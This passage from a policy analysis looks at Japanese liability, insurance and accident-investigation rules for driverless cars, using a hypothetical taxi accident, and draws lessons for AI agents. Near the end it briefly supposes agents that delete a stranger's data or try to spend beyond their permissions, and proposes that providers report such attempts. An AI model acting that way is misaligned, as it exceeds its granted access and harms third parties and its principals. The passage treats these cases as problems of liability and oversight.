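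Two of the obstacles in Europe do not exist in Japan, which has a single Civil Code and needs no agreement among 27 governments. The claim that the proposal was premature deserves more attention, because when the Commission abandoned it, the new product rules had not yet applied to any accident and nobody knew how many victims would still need help with proof. However, the text of the rules already shows that those victims would include people with purely financial losses and victims of discrimination. Easier proof would help these two groups only if someone had been careless.

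### Japanese views of the directive

Japanese officials have studied the directive but have not recommended it as a model. The Consumer Affairs Agency first wants to see how it works in practice. The Commission must publish its first evaluation of the directive by December 2030, covering costs, benefits and the availability of insurance, with a comparison with other OECD countries. The Panel aims to report as early as June 2027, when European courts will hardly have begun to apply the rules.

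Osawa, a member of the Consumer Commission, wanted faster action, and Japan could adopt parts of the directive now. The rule on updates, which the consultant Ando favoured, concerns robots and other goods that the Act already covers. If the Diet also applied court-ordered disclosure to claims for breach of contract and negligence, it could help people whose claims fall outside product liability, such as the hotel guest who needs the provider's records.

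## A driverless car accident: proof, insurance and investigation

Suppose a driverless taxi turns right at a junction in Tokyo and hits a pedestrian on the crossing. She breaks her leg, and her damages, including those for pain, come to ¥5 million. The taxi company had looked after the car properly, and nobody can say why the AI failed to stop. The pedestrian will very probably get her money, and may get it before anyone has explained the accident, whereas a person harmed by an AI agent in similar circumstances might get nothing.

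Japan makes the company that operates a driverless car responsible for accidents, requires insurance, and leaves companies to resolve disputes about the AI. Road accidents are therefore the one area where Japan already has working rules for most of what the Panel wants to study on victim relief, records, insurance and accident investigation.

### What she would otherwise have to prove

Without a special law for cars, the pedestrian would have to prove that negligence or a defect caused the collision. METI expects this to require technical expertise and evidence that the companies hold.

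How difficult this is depends partly on the software. In a rule-based system, separate parts of the program detect objects, predict their movements and choose a path, and programmers have written the rules for the last two. An engineer can check whether the car failed to detect the pedestrian, or detected her but wrongly predicted that she would wait. An "end-to-end" system uses a single AI model for everything from perception to control. Its records may contain camera images and steering commands but no readable explanation linking them. デジタル社会推進会議's *モビリティ・ロードマップ 2026* (2026), the government's transport plan, acknowledges that it is hard to verify afterwards why such a system made a decision. It also says that these systems may become the core of automated driving, since they are cheaper to introduce and don't need detailed 3D maps.

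#### Getting the records

A Japanese court can order a company to produce documents. If a party to the lawsuit refuses, or destroys a document to keep it from the other side, the court may accept the other side's account of what the document contained. If the other side has almost no other way to prove the fact it needed the document for, the court may accept that fact as true. A company being sued could therefore lose the case by refusing to hand over the driving data.

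The threat is much weaker against a company outside the lawsuit. If the pedestrian sues only the taxi company, and the developer ignores an order to produce its test results, it risks only a non-criminal fine. Trade secrets are another obstacle. Under a 2008 Supreme Court decision, a court has to weigh the harm disclosure would do to the company against the document's importance as evidence.

METI's study group also noted that, even with better court orders, a developer may prefer to pay the claimant rather than reveal how its system works. This is good for the claimant, but other developers and the authorities learn nothing about the fault. The group therefore wanted regulators to have their own ways of collecting safety information.

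#### Presuming negligence or a defect

Courts have sometimes made proof easier in medical and environmental cases. In 1957, the Supreme Court held a doctor negligent after a patient's injection became infected. It found that either the solution was bad or the needle had not been properly disinfected, but did not decide which. In 1996, it held that a doctor who ignores the instructions supplied with a drug is presumed negligent if an accident follows, unless the doctor had a good reason.

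The 1957 reasoning would only partly help the pedestrian. In that case the same doctor was responsible for both possible mistakes, but here a dirty sensor may be the taxi company's fault and a bad model the developer's. A court could know that one of the two must have been careless and still not know which should pay. METI regards all these presumptions as exceptions that courts cannot simply apply to AI. It thinks a court might consider one where, for instance, life or health is at stake or the uncertainty is very great. An injury such as a broken leg might qualify, but overpaying for a pair of earphones almost certainly would not.

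In product liability cases, some courts have presumed a defect if the claimant was using the product normally and an abnormal event caused the harm. The Sendai High Court did this in 2010 for the mobile phone that burned its owner. A taxi that suddenly swerves onto an empty pavement has clearly behaved abnormally, but this is much harder to establish if a taxi brakes half a second late for someone stepping out from behind a parked van. No system can prevent every accident, so the pedestrian might have to show that the car should have prevented this one.

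#### When only the statistics are known

Victims who prove a defect may still lose if nobody can tell which injuries it caused. METI cites an American example in which a manufacturer sells cars that have three collisions in every 10,000 trips, one of them because of a design defect. Each victim can show only a one-in-three chance that the defect caused the accident, so all three could lose.

Statistics can still support a claim if there is other evidence. In 1969, the Supreme Court accepted that X-rays had caused a patient's skin cancer, partly because of the statistical link between the two and partly because the cancer had appeared only where doctors had applied the X-rays. Similarly, a record that the car lost track of the pedestrian just before the collision could turn a one-in-three chance into a convincing case.

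Where no such evidence exists, courts have some precedent for awarding damages in proportion to the probability of causation. The Osaka District Court did so in 1994 for some people who said they had Minamata disease, a form of mercury poisoning caused by industrial pollution. It divided them into four groups by symptoms and awarded 40%, 30%, 20% or 15% of a base amount. METI thinks such judgments have a narrow scope, and the probability would often be hard to estimate for an AI whose software changes every few weeks.

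### The operator has to prove its innocence

Under the Automobile Liability Security Act of 1955, the pedestrian avoids almost all of this. Article 3 makes whoever operates a car for their own benefit liable if the car kills or injures another person. To avoid liability, the operator must prove that it and any driver took due care, that the victim or some other outsider was at fault, and that the car had no defect or malfunction.

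The pedestrian has to prove only that the taxi injured her while in operation and how much she lost. If nobody can explain why the AI failed to stop the taxi, the company cannot show that the vehicle was free of defects, so it has to pay. In practice, this is close to liability without fault.

The Act covers death and injury but not property, so the pedestrian would need another legal basis to claim for a broken laptop. It also protects only "another person", so the owner of a private driverless car who is hurt while riding alone in it normally cannot claim. The owner has to rely on their own accident insurance or sue the manufacturer.

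#### Who operates a car without a driver

The operator is whoever controls the car's use and benefits from it. A government study group decided in 2018 to keep this rule for cars up to Level 4, at which a car drives without human help under set conditions. It reasoned that owners and transport companies still control and profit from such cars, and that the rule gets money to victims quickly.

Driverless taxis raised a new question about who counts as the operator when a taxi company hires a technology company to run the cars. The transport ministry's *自動運転ワーキンググループ 中間とりまとめ* (2025), an interim report by its working group on automated driving, concluded that the taxi company remains the operator because it gives the instructions. The technology company resembles a hired driver and is normally not an operator, unless it uses the cars without permission. If a town or a non-profit group runs the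 service, it is the operator. Passengers are never operators, because they have no duty to stop the car and don't earn the fares.

Hiring a contractor does not weaken the victim's position. The taxi company must still make sure the contractor updates the software and maps, repairs the cars and checks the remote monitoring equipment. If the contractor neglects any of this, the company cannot claim to have taken due care. The working group also expects a car to stay safe when it receives incorrect data from outside or loses its connection, so a network failure is unlikely to be an excuse.

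### From the first payment to the recovery claim

Every car on a Japanese road must be insured. This compulsory insurance pays up to ¥1.2 million for an injury and ¥30 million for a death. For a permanent disability, the limit ranges from ¥750,000 to ¥40 million, depending on severity. Because the pedestrian recovers fully, her limit is ¥1.2 million. She can claim directly from the insurer, without waiting for the taxi company to admit anything.

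Suppose she started to cross just as the signal changed, and was 20% to blame. The taxi company then owes her ¥4 million of her ¥5 million. The compulsory insurer still pays the full ¥1.2 million, because it makes no deduction unless the victim was at least 70% to blame. The other ¥2.8 million comes from the taxi company, or more likely from the voluntary insurance that most vehicle owners also buy.

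Insurers have prepared for cases where even the operator may not be liable. 日本損害保険協会 (2024), the General Insurance Association of Japan, points to an addition to voluntary policies that covers the cost of helping victims when the policyholder may turn out not to be liable, such as after an accident caused by a vehicle defect or a hacker. If there is no liable operator to claim from, as with some stolen cars, a government scheme pays up to the limits of compulsory insurance. The 2018 study group thought this scheme could also help victims of a hacked car whose owner had taken proper precautions.

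Once the pedestrian has received her ¥4 million, the insurers can try to recover it from the car's manufacturer. To do so, they have to prove that the car had a defect and that the defect caused the collision, and for that they need records that the pedestrian did not.

| Step | What someone must show | Main records | Who usually has them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory insurance pays ¥1.2 million | The car injured her, and what she lost | Accident certificate, medical records, proof of income | Police, hospital, employer |
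| Taxi company or its insurer pays ¥2.8 million | The full loss, and how far she was to blame | Signal timing, camera footage, police report | Police, taxi company, nearby shops |
| Taxi company denies liability | Proper care, an outsider's fault and no defect | Maintenance, update and monitoring logs, driving data | Taxi company, contractor, developer |
| Insurers claim ¥4 million from the manufacturer | A defect that caused the collision | Driving data, software version, test results, earlier failures | Manufacturer, developer |

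An insurer is much better placed than an injured person to make the last claim. If an expert analysis of the software costs ¥10 million, it isn't worth commissioning for a single claim of ¥4 million. But an insurer that has paid for 20 similar accidents has ¥80 million at stake and can look for a pattern across them. If the insurer never brings the claim, taxi companies and other policyholders pay for the manufacturer's defects through their premiums, and the manufacturer has less reason to fix those defects.

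### The 2024 proposals and what followed

The Digital Agency's working group on automated driving considered whether to replace this system. デジタル庁's *第5回事務局資料* (2024), a record of opinions from its fourth meeting, sets out three choices:

- Abolish the operator's strict liability, or make it depend on negligence, and require manufacturers to disprove a defect.
- Free both operators and manufacturers from liability if they meet set standards, and pay victims from a public fund to which manufacturers contribute.
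- Keep the present law, and make sure that operators and insurers can really recover their money from manufacturers.

The first choice gives manufacturers the strongest reason to make cars safe, but the victim has to deal with a company that knows far more about the car than the operator does. With the fund, safety would depend on regulators, whose standards could be too lax to prevent enough accidents or so strict that they keep useful cars off the road. Delay would also do harm, since 2,547 people died on Japan's roads in 2025, and in about 96% of fatal accidents the driver mainly responsible had broken a traffic rule. Under the present law, how well the system works depends on the recovery claim, which is simple if the operator and the manufacturer belong to the same group and can settle it by contract, but difficult if they are unrelated.

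The government has so far kept the present law. The Digital Agency's group, which finished in May 2024, focused on making liability more predictable. According to the agency's August 2024 summary, the group wanted specific, measurable safety standards, and wanted authorities and courts to give proper weight to compliance with them when deciding administrative, criminal or civil responsibility. It also wanted an independent body with legal powers to investigate accidents.

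In later work on the standards, the transport ministry's working group adopted the principle that a driverless car should cause no accident as long as everyone else obeys traffic law, and should avoid accidents as far as possible when they do not. The benchmark is a "competent and careful human driver". Such a standard would help with the recovery claim, because the insurers could test how the car's software handles a pedestrian on a crossing and compare the result with what a competent and careful driver would have done. 日本時事新聞 reported that the ministry published draft rules for vehicles without a driver's seat on 19 November 2026 and invited comments until 19 December.

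The ministry plans to submit a bill extending recall duties from carmakers to the developers of driving systems, according to IT之家, a Chinese technology site citing Nikkei Asia. The bill would go to the Diet session that opens in January 2027. It is meant to address the problem that a carmaker that bought its system from another company may be unable to find or correct a fault quickly. A recall duty does not compensate anyone, but a record of faults that the developer had to correct would be valuable evidence for an insurer.

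By May 2026, the authorities had granted only 12 permits for Level 4 driving, mostly for short or limited trials. There is some urgency, though, because the government wants 10,000 driverless service vehicles by the 2030 financial year, and the American company Waymo plans to start a commercial taxi service in Tokyo in 2027.

### Who should investigate, and what happens to the answers

At present, a committee at the Institute for Traffic Accident Research and Data Analysis, a private foundation, investigates accidents involving automated cars. It has no legal powers and depends on people being willing to talk. By May 2025 it had completed one investigation, and in one case it could not properly interview some of those involved, such as the victim.

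The transport ministry's working group wants driverless car accidents to be investigated by the Japan Transport Safety Board, which already investigates aircraft, railway and shipping accidents. The Board is independent, can demand reports and objects, and can make recommendations to ministers. It would investigate deaths, serious injuries and accidents that could easily have caused them, such as a car overturning or catching fire, as well as dangerous violations that hurt nobody, such as running a red light. The ministry itself would collect and analyse minor accidents and near misses.

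Two practical problems remain. Countries are still negotiating which data an automated car must record, although Japan could set its own requirements first. The engineers who understand the software may work abroad, so the Board would have to reach them through the Japanese carmaker, importer or transport company they work with. In July 2026, the government was still studying the change, including whether the change needed a new law. The government now plans to revise the Board's rules, IT之家 reported.

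#### Punishment and candour

The Board investigates causes rather than assigning blame, but an engineer who talks to it may still worry about prosecution. Japan's Penal Code punishes people who negligently cause death or injury, and courts have used accident investigators' reports in criminal trials. In 1997, a Japan Airlines plane pitched violently on its way to Nagoya, and a flight attendant later died. Prosecutors charged the captain, and the court admitted the official accident report as evidence before acquitting him in 2004.

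The Digital Agency's group heard similar concerns about driverless cars. Its secretariat's notes of May 2024 record the view that it is difficult to identify what or who caused an accident, or to judge afterwards what anyone could have foreseen. All the blame might then fall on someone who happened to be close to the accident, and fear of this could discourage others from working on the technology. Traffic law also relies heavily on criminal penalties for drivers, which have no one to apply to when there is no driver. One suggestion was to create duties for manufacturers, backed by criminal penalties.

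Tatsuhiko Inatani, a criminal law professor at Kyoto University and a member of METI's study group, has argued that sanctions should target companies rather than individual employees. He favours agreements under which prosecutors hold off on prosecuting a company if it cooperates and fixes the problem. In the taxi case, the developer could avoid a trial by revealing what went wrong and correcting it. Engineers would then have less to fear from answering questions honestly, and the company would have a strong reason to encourage them to do so.

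Victims may see this as a way for rich companies to pay to avoid punishment. A trial may also be the only time those responsible have to answer in public. But victims who want punishment may want it for the company rather than an engineer. After a train derailed near Amagasaki in 2005 and killed 107 people, courts acquitted the railway's former presidents, and some bereaved families campaigned for a law to punish companies. They and Inatani agree that the organisation matters more than the individual, but they would probably disagree about how much leniency it should earn by cooperating.

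A reasonable compromise would treat statements and data differently. Prosecutors would be barred from using what an engineer tells the Board, so that the engineer could speak freely. Police, victims and insurers should be able to get the car's driving data, which exists whether or not the engineer is interviewed. Deliberately hiding a known danger or deleting records should remain punishable, since protecting such conduct would not make anyone more honest. The Board should also publish its technical findings in full, so that a victim or insurer who cannot afford ¥10 million for an expert could rely on them.

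### What would carry over to AI agents

The reversed burden of proof is the part of the system most useful for AI agents, and it does not require a register. If a company's agent deleted a stranger's data, the company could be liable unless it proved that it had taken care and that the agent had not malfunctioned. The stranger would not have to explain how the AI worked. This would not help the buyer of the ¥50,000 earphones, whose first problem is whether there is a contract with the shop.

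It is less obvious who operates an agent. A company that lets an agent answer its customers is much like the taxi company. A consumer with a shopping agent is partly like a car's passenger and partly like its owner. The consumer chooses the task and benefits from it, but the provider updates the software, monitors it and earns the fees. The provider is the better choice of operator when an agent harms strangers, because it can prevent more accidents and buy insurance for all its users at once.

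Compulsory insurance is harder to transfer from cars to AI agents. The police can find uninsured cars because cars have number plates and regular inspections, but anyone can copy an agent in seconds and run it on a server abroad. Insuring providers would be more practical than insuring individual agents, and the insurance requirement could be enforced where agents need someone's cooperation. For example, banks and card companies could refuse payments from agents whose provider has no insurance. For agents that nobody can trace, Japan could copy the government scheme for victims of hit-and-run drivers, though someone would have to finance it.

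Losses caused by AI agents also differ from those in car accidents. Insurers have decades of data on injuries such as broken legs, and one car can injure only so many people at a time. A deleted database may be worth nothing, or its loss may ruin a company. And if a faulty update made 5,000 hotel cancellations fail, a policy that paid at most ¥100 million per event would cover only half of the ¥200 million bill. Spending limits that the agent cannot override would make such losses more predictable and the insurance cheaper. A law might also start with injury and damage to property or data, where a high minimum cover is easiest to justify, and leave purely financial losses to contracts for now.

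AI agents would need a log equivalent to a car's driving data. To be useful, it would have to record the user's instruction, the agent's permissions, the model version, each action and each reply from outside, such as a hotel's confirmation number. The log would also reveal a great deal about the user's life, so the law would have to limit who may see it and how long the provider keeps it. Users should be able to get their own log without going to court.

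Few failures by agents would justify an official investigation, because most cause too little financial loss. The transport ministry's treatment of red lights suggests a sensible exception. An agent that tries to spend beyond its permissions, and fails only because the bank refuses the payment, harms nobody but has the same fault as one that succeeds. If providers had to report such attempts, regulators could discover a dangerous update before it caused anyone to lose money, and insurers would begin to get the data they need to set premiums.
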